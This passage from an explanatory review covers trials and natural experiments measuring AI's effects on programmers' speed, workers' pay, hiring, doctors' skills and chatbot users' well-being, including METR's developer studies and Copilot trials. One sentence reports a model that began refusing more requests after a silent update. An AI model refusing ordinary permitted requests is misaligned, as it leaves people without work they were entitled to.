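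The 27 per cent gain is also an effect on the treated, meaning the developers who adopted Copilot, rather than on everyone offered it. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the developers never tried Copilot, and at Microsoft only 8.5 per cent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised that to 42.5 per cent. With that uptake, the gain among everyone offered the tool is less than 12 per cent, which is the more useful figure for a manager who can buy licences but can't make people use them.

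A count of pull requests can rise without more work getting done, for example if developers split their changes into smaller pieces. The evidence on quality is mixed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of changes after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, developers compiled their code nearly twice as often, but the compilation succeeded less often, which may mean they were accepting suggestions and then compiling to see whether they worked. Later studies of company rollouts also find that more code doesn't bring a proportional increase in finished software (MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarizes one). *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) traces part of the shortfall to the colleagues who have to review the code.

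### Giving the tool to some tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, randomized tasks instead of people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each, and the programmers recorded their own time and usually their screens.

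Because each programmer worked under both conditions, differences between programmers mattered much less than in the Copilot trials. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin toss, AI could not change what counted as a task. But the design misses any benefit that comes from people attempting projects they would have skipped without AI. It also needs programmers who will do half of their work without AI, a requirement that later caused serious problems.

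When the programmers could use AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw gap was 34 per cent, but random assignment had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the programmers' earlier estimates, and the 19 per cent figure adjusts for this. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

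Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were also large (1.1 million lines of code on average) and full of unwritten conventions that the models had no information about. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Someone starting a small project from scratch, or working on unfamiliar code, might well have been faster with the same tools.

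### Feeling faster

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated well with the actual times, at about 0.6 in both conditions. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because a programmer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The slowdown may even have depended on this mistake. Programmers in the AI condition were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down, and cared only about speed, would have stopped using it.

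Some programmers may have cared about things other than speed. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and the screen recordings show them spending less time writing code and more time waiting, checking and doing nothing visible. They might reasonably have preferred to finish a little later but less tired, particularly because METR was paying them $150 an hour.

Self-reported gains have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may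 hardly matter to the project. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR knows of no other study that collected both perceived and measured speed from the same people on the same measure, so it's unclear how much these newer estimates are inflated.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

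| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the work took less time. Both new intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

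The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. If these developers gained the most from AI, the trial's estimate is too low for developers in general. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant developers less reason to accept the trial's rules.

Of the developers who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said in surveys that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding tasks like these can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, which reduces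 the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24 per cent. If the developer withholds two of the three tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only eight tasks, and AI reduces their total from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10 per cent.

In both cases, random assignment still gives a fair answer for the developers and tasks that remain, but they aren't the ones people most want to know about. Unfinished tasks were a separate problem that damaged the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people mostly abandoned long and tedious tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

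The remaining problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers often work on an unrelated task while waiting for an agent. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first task makes AI look slower than it is, but counting only the minutes spent typing instructions leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, such as in how many tests they wrote, so the times may not be for equivalent work. Some had also begun choosing tasks that suit agents, so hours saved may overstate the value gained, as in the survey.

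METR judges the first two problems to be the most serious, and both hide some of the speed-up. This makes it easy to accept METR's conclusion that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the improvement. The refusals don't establish the size either, because they show how much developers like working with AI or expect from it, and developers in the first trial had expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down.

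An earlier trial also had trouble keeping a control group. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. As a tool becomes more popular, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do become less typical.

METR has considered several remedies, including higher pay, shorter experiments and assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. The last would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably make even more of them refuse to take part. In November 2026 METR tried giving everyone AI instead. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes this pilot, which randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same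 program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they got there 1.8 times as fast.

Everyone in the pilot had a capable model and the same task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't keep a favourite task out of the study. Counting only active time also excludes the hours spent waiting for agents. But the comparison group used an older AI, as in a company's A/B test, so the pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI. It also used a single task with a clear score, which is the kind of work where a better model is most likely to make a difference.

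*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's other recent result on this subject, which is based on internal records, surveys and about 15 interviews rather than a trial. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

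### What the worker gets out of it

If a programmer on a fixed salary completes 26 per cent more tasks, the employer gets the extra work. The programmer may eventually get a raise or a promotion, or may just get more tasks. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though nobody actually had to. METR puts little weight on this result, partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value.

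Cui and colleagues counted tasks, code updates and successful builds, but did not measure pay, stress or job security. Accenture had run another Copilot trial, which it abandoned after laying off 42 per cent of the participants. Cui and colleagues don't suggest that Copilot had anything to do with the layoffs. Losing their jobs surely mattered more to those participants than any change in their weekly pull requests, but the layoffs matter to the analysis because they left gaps in the data. Including the remaining data from that trial lowers the combined estimate from 26 to 21 per cent.

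One trial directly tested whether using AI builds skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave randomly chosen consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science problems outside their expertise. The 573 participants attempted three tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three, but lower than professional data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did not do detectably better than the control group.

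As in several of the school trials, assistance improved participants' performance but apparently not the skill they retained. That hardly matters to a consultant who needs a data analysis once a year. But someone who hopes to become a data scientist has learned less than the finished work suggests, and an employer who promotes people based on such work may overestimate what they know. The consultancy's research institute ran the trial jointly with an academic and an OpenAI researcher. They deserve credit for including the test without ChatGPT, since it made the product look less impressive.

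Workers can also benefit from AI in ways that output figures don't capture. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, finds that people who save time with AI tend to take it as leisure at work instead of producing more, and are more satisfied with their jobs even if their output is flat. An employer's trial that measured only output would miss this benefit. However, relatively few workers in the survey were clearly better off once the researchers also considered which tasks AI had taken over, because it sometimes took the fulfilling ones. The survey has no control group, so it can't rule out that contented workers are more inclined to report saving time. A trial could test this by asking both groups about their hours, breaks and satisfaction.

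When workers use AI, their customers' interests are also at stake. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where AI assisted human customer service agents. The agents worked faster and customers rated them more highly, but customers were no less likely to need to contact the company again. Whether service appears to have improved therefore depends on whether a company looks at ratings or repeat contacts. Customers probably valued the quicker and more pleasant conversation, but they had contacted the company to get something fixed. The assistant also narrowed the gap in ratings between stronger and weaker agents, and it disrupted the way some of the best agents worked.

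### An average of zero in Kenya

Small-business owners are a simpler case in one respect, because they keep the profits and so benefit if AI advice improves the business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Kenya in which a random group of entrepreneurs could ask an AI mentor for business advice. On average, it made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained from the advice, but those whose businesses had been struggling did worse with it.

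A large enough trial with a split like this could pass the average test for harmlessness described earlier, even though the AI had made many of its users poorer. The Kenyan researchers could detect the split because they knew how each business had been doing before the lottery. Comparing strong businesses that had AI with strong businesses that didn't is still a fair randomized comparison, and so is comparing weak businesses in the same way. But each comparison uses only part of the sample, so subgroup results are less certain than the average, especially if researchers look at many subgroups and report the most striking.

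The Copilot trials showed the opposite pattern. Less experienced developers at Microsoft were more likely to adopt the tool and seemed to gain more from it, though the estimates are noisy. One plausible reason is that programmers discover bad advice sooner. A junior programmer can run suggested code and see at once whether it works, but a shopkeeper who cuts prices on an AI's advice may not find out for months that it was a mistake, and so needs good judgement to recognize bad suggestions in advance.

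### Job applicants and the AI interviewer

In hiring, the people most affected by an AI system may never have chosen to use it. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, 2025) tested an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills for the recruiter. The system belongs to the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four authors work.

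Aka and colleagues' larger experiment used a real vacancy for a junior software engineer, which drew nearly 37,000 applications. They dropped everyone who had applied more than once, which left 34,493 people. Of these, 25,536 had been randomly assigned to a process that began with the AI interview, and the other 8,957 to ordinary screening by CV. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which process each had come through, and passed 54 per cent of those from the AI process and 34 per cent of the others.

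Although thousands of people applied, that result rests on 70 finalists. The percentages represent 19 of 35 finalists against 12 of 35. Randomly reshuffling the group labels among the finalists produces a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics lowers that figure to 3 per cent. The smaller experiment is more convincing about the report itself, because all 1,108 candidates had already completed the AI interview and the lottery decided only whether their recruiter saw the report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed the final interview, against 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it.

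The report probably helps recruiters choose people whom hiring managers will like. Aka and colleagues have no data on performance after hiring, so it is unknown whether those people are better at the job.

The AI interviews took applicants much more time than they saved recruiters. Three-quarters of the applicants invited didn't complete the interview, and in practice recruiters ignored those applicants. The roughly 6,400 who did complete it spent about 4,170 hours in total. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process saved recruiters 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour saved. At the paper's wage of $55 an hour, the employer saved about $4,300, but nobody estimated the dollar value of the applicants' time.

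The interview benefited applicants who could demonstrate skills that their CVs undersold. Those whose ranking improved most had 2.7 years of experience on average, compared with 5.6 years for those whose ranking fell most. The interview also exposed exaggerated CVs. About 21 per cent of those who completed it had listed at least one required skill in which the AI gave them the lowest possible rating. An independent expert who checked 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's ratings.

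The interview may also have deterred applicants whom employers would want. Aka and colleagues cite a trial by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the number who continued with their applications by about 53 per cent, and it deterred women and the most qualified applicants most. In Aka and colleagues' own data, women were only slightly more likely than men to drop out, and an applicant's predicted chance of passing had little effect on whether they did.

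Five months later, 21 per cent of the people who had completed the AI interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16 per cent of those who had never completed it. The interview can hardly have caused this difference, since the first group had failed it. More likely, people willing to spend 40 minutes talking to an AI are searching harder for work. If micro1 had only compared those who completed the interview with those who didn't, the interview would have appeared to help applicants find jobs.

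The lottery supports a less favorable estimate. Both processes had the same 35 places for finalists, so the AI interview could change who got a place but not how many people did. The interview took about ten minutes per applicant, averaged over everyone assigned to it. Applicants as a group would benefit only if the people hired this way ended up in jobs that suited them better or lasted longer, and researchers would need to follow them after they were hired to find out.

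## Staggered rollouts, before-and-after comparisons and other natural experiments

A trial needs some people to go without AI, which METR's programmers increasingly refused to do. But most employers and hospitals introduce AI gradually, without randomizing who gets it first, so some people get it months before others. A quasi-experiment uses that gap to compare people with and without AI. Nobody has to give up AI for the study, and the records often cover thousands of people. However, it is hard to show that the early and late groups are comparable.

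### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to one customer-support team in March and to another in the summer. The table uses invented numbers to show how many customer problems the average agent solved per day.

| Team | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the assistant in March | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Still waiting | 18 | 22 | +4 |

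A manager who looked only at the first team would credit the assistant with 6 extra problems a day, and one who compared the two teams in April would say 4. The first answer ignores whatever else helped both teams that spring, perhaps simpler questions from customers. The second ignores the first team's head start. Difference-in-differences deals with both by subtracting one change from the other:

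$$(26-20)-(22-18)=2.$$

This answer is correct only if the first team would also have improved by 4 without the assistant. Under this condition, called the parallel-trends assumption, the teams may start at different levels but would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

The assumption easily fails when teams choose for themselves when to adopt. A keen team may be improving quickly anyway. If it would have gained 6 without the assistant, the assistant had no effect, and the estimate of 2 comes entirely from the team's own faster improvement. For a struggling team, the estimate can be too high or too low. If the team asked for help after an unusually bad February, it would probably have recovered by April regardless, and the estimate wrongly includes that recovery in the assistant's effect. But if its best people were leaving and its output would have slipped from 20 to 19,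 the assistant added 7 problems a day, and the estimate misses most of the benefit.

Researchers usually look for such differences in the months before adoption. If the two teams' results rose and fell together for a year, it is easier to believe that they would have continued to do so without the AI. This check can't detect other changes that begin at the same time as the AI. For example, a new manager might bring in the assistant and also reorganize the shifts.

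### The customer-support rollout

The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). A large customer-support operation gave its agents an AI assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14 per cent on average, according to a summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Less experienced agents gained more than that, and highly skilled agents gained less. A likely reason is that the assistant suggested things that good agents already knew to say.

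The assistant ran on an early language model, so the 14 per cent gain is a poor guide to what a current model would add. The larger gain for novices may not last either, since a model that knows more than the best agents could help those agents too. That pattern also does not hold in every job. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of roughly 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most but experienced programmers got the productivity gains.

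### Time saved and pay unchanged in Denmark

Issues resolved per hour matter to the employer. To find out what workers themselves got from AI, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys on chatbot use to Danish government records of pay and hours. The main survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

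In 2024, chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if it didn't. Monthly records show that these users already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 2024 figures alone could have made the gap look like an effect of using AI. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since ChatGPT's release, the difference between users and non-users was close to zero. They could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2 per cent in either direction.

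Yet many users said that chatbots saved them time. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3 per cent, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users (85 per cent) spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure, so there was little reason for their recorded hours to change. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI. Workers reported checking chatbots' output and writing rules for their use, and teachers trying to detect AI-written homework.

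Pay rises only if the employer notices the extra work, values it and shares the proceeds. If users produced 3 per cent more and their employers passed all of it on, pay would rise by 3 per cent, and the study would have detected that. If employers passed on a third, pay would rise by 1 per cent, which the study could have missed. The average result is therefore consistent with a small gain in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable gain among people who reported saving more than an hour a day, which is harder to explain. Either their employers kept nearly all of the benefit or, like the programmers in METR's first trial, these workers overestimated it. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

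These findings don't rule out a benefit to workers. People who work the same hours for the same pay may find the work easier or more interesting, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may value chatbots for that reason. But workers may be worse off if they spend the time they save on dull checking, and pay records would look the same in either case.

In the records, chatbot users did become more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them move, but they may also have used chatbots because a new job gave them more to ask. The 12-point difference does not measure AI's effect on their earnings, because people often change occupation for better pay. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also moved.

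Difference-in-differences would also miss a fall in pay that AI caused for everyone in an occupation, because the changes for users and non-users would cancel out. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed stable at about 20 per cent. Their records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

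In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise.

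It is less clear how much of the doubling was due to AI. Developers chose when to start, and the early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, and estimated the general trend from developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to a total gain of 46 per cent by April 2026. They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 (if none of the remaining increase came from AI) and 2.09 (if all of it did).

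Even the lower figure could be too high. Most of it rests on the link between accumulated use and output, and productive developers accumulate use faster, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Staggered start dates can also distort the estimate. Suppose AI adds 2 units to a person's output in the first month and 6 in the second, and that one team starts in January and another in February. From January to February, AI raises the late team's output by 2 and the early team's by a further 4. An analysis that uses the early team as the benchmark would estimate AI's effect as 2 − 4 = −2, even though AI helped both teams. Two methods avoid this error by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet started. Their estimates of the average gain are 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because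 the methods attribute a steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI.

The pull requests seem to have been real work. Their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their changes into smaller pieces. But the company's reviewers couldn't keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review took over much of the work. The flat rate of reverts is therefore only mildly reassuring, since people who read less code notice fewer reasons to undo it, and some faults take longer to surface. The change also added about one active day a month for developers, and off-hours activity rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Nobody measured whether the company's customers got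 a better product.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured effects closer to the final product. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

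| Outcome | Estimated level with all three tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers' coding activity rose by 180 per cent, but they released only 30 per cent more software, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a gain six times the increase in releases. Even the 30 per cent figure may overstate what the public gained. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

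Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human effort, such as review, as well as the output of the stage before. In their model, if AI multiplies the earlier output by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}.$$

Here θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output. The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The overloaded reviewers at He and colleagues' company fit this account. However, some of the shrinkage could occur because AI writes longer code to do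 the same job.

Parallel trends were a serious concern in this study because developers tend to adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was active on the same date one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately. The estimate can therefore include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. As a check, they applied the method to two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects. Their estimate for autocomplete, about 40 per cent more commits, also falls within the Copilot trials' confidence interval for pull requests.

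### Endoscopists before and after AI

The weakest common design has no comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used it in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

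That share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The confidence interval for the 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors were all experienced, but a few months of help from AI may have made them less watchful without it.

The review lists other possible explanations: detection may already have been falling, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have mattered. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study has only the top row of the earlier table, with no comparison group of centres without the software. If detection had fallen by 4 points in similar centres without it over the same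 months, AI would account for only 2 of the 6 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but unrecorded differences could still have contributed to it.

A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

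| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it (a ratio of 1.03). Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept more than half of their improvement. But three of them, who had found fewer polyps than most from the start, did very few procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

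For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with Poland, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study therefore doesn't refute the Polish study, and it shares most of the same weaknesses, including the lack of a comparison group. It is reasonable to suspect that unaided detection falls after doctors use AI, but nobody has yet tested this well. Randomly choosing which centres get the software first, and regularly testing doctors' unaided detection at every centre, would be a much better test.

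### What a phased launch would need

Despite these problems, quasi-experiments can answer questions that trials mostly can't. The Danish records cover two years after ChatGPT's release, and the study of the software company covers 28 months, whereas few trials last longer than a school term. Samples of tens of thousands of people also let researchers rule out quite small effects. And when researchers examine payslips or code afterwards, knowing about the study can't have changed how people behaved.

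However, waiting for the data does not solve the problem of finding people without AI. By the last months of He and colleagues' study, only 36 developers were still working without it. The best time to collect comparison data is during the launch, while some people still do not have access. The expert who recommended phased launches to Paskov and colleagues wanted companies to plan them with academics.

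Such a launch is useful only if the company records why each group got access when it did. Paskov and colleagues consider the timing a plausible substitute for random assignment if it depends on factors such as server capacity or geography rather than on the users themselves. They also mention launches by user tier, but these are riskier, because people who pay for the most expensive subscription probably differ from other users in how fast their work is changing. Choosing the order at random would be better still. It takes almost no extra effort and turns the launch into a field experiment, as it did for the manufacturer in the Copilot trials.

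The company also needs to record when it offered each person the product and when that person first used it. People often start using a product because they are about to be busy, but they don't control when it is offered to them. With both dates, researchers can estimate the effect of the offer and the effect on those who took it up.

Researchers also need to know which system people were using. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. To track such changes, a company would have to log the exact model version, its instructions and its safety filters for each user over time. The software company's logs did not even record which model a developer used, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether better models or more practice explained the later gains.

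Measuring outcomes is the hardest part. The company needs the same measurements for people who have the product, people who are waiting and people who tried it and stopped, starting well before the launch. Its own usage logs can't provide this, because they don't cover people without the product. If it releases a new model to existing customers, those still waiting use the old model, so the comparison is between two versions, as in an A/B test. To learn whether people are better off with the product than without it, the company would have to study a staggered launch to new users, such as one school district after another, and arrange for tests or surveys in the districts that are waiting. The wait would also have to be long enough for the outcome to change. Two weeks between the first group and the last might be enough to measure how fast people finish their work, but not whether they lose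 a skill or earn more.

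## Experiments that add or remove chat assistants in everyday life

Most people who want a general chat assistant already have one, so researchers can rarely use people waiting for access as a comparison group, as they can with school districts waiting for an AI tutor. To study how these assistants affect people's lives, researchers instead either ask people to use one more than they otherwise would, or run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay existing users to stop for a while.

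### Why starting and stopping can give different answers

An assigned-use trial estimates the effect of telling people to use an assistant, for example to chat with it about their feelings for ten minutes every weekday. Participants may include both people who already did this and people who never would have. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk differently from people who open a chatbot for their own reasons. In a deactivation experiment, participants stop using the assistant for the tasks they already used it for, which may be mostly working on spreadsheets and finding recipes.

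Experiments that add AI use and experiments that remove it can give opposite results even for the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's well-being would be 50 out of 100 without AI, 54 with 20 minutes of it a day and 52 with 40 minutes, because the first 20 minutes solve practical problems and the next 20 replace time with friends. If she currently uses it for 20 minutes, a trial that assigned her another 20 would find that AI lowered her well-being by 2 points, while a deactivation experiment would find that losing AI lowered it by 4. Both results would be correct, but the first would not be a good reason to quit using AI.

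An experiment that briefly blocks a chat assistant measures the effect of living without AI together with the disruption of giving it up. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help, and may not start again right away when researchers block the website.

### Four weeks of assigned conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large trials that assigned people to use a chatbot. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran it with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Neither variation made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people or dependence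 on the chatbot.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, with the same weakness, among users of the companion site Character.AI over about a year. Every participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people are better or worse off with it than without it.

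Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chat assistant sought a relationship with its user. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding ones were cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

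Averaged over the month, conversations with the relationship-seeking versions left people's mood 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than conversations with the relationship-avoiding ones (interval 1.4 to 3.7). The advantage shrank over the sessions. If it shrank steadily, the slopes Kirk and colleagues report imply that it fell from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last. On questionnaires at the end of the month, the two groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make any difference above 0.1 SD unlikely.

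Like an A/B test, though, this compares one AI with another. To get closer to a comparison with no AI, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and then returned a month later. People who had discussed politics with the AI for a month ended up with slightly better emotional health than this group (by 0.09 SD), but people who had discussed personal and emotional matters did not. This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

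Participants grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions while enjoying them less. In the first session, people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who used them felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI company in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", similar to the conflict between impulsive and considered preferences described earlier. They classify 23 per cent of participants as wanting their AI more while liking it less. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would fit this description by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative, and it implies about one extra such person for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding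 one.

### Trials with a comparator other than AI

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, describes a French trial that asked a random group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they saw less of other people. According to Osmonbekov (2026), a reporter at Fortune, the trial had 12,365 participants, and they found the conversations pleasant.

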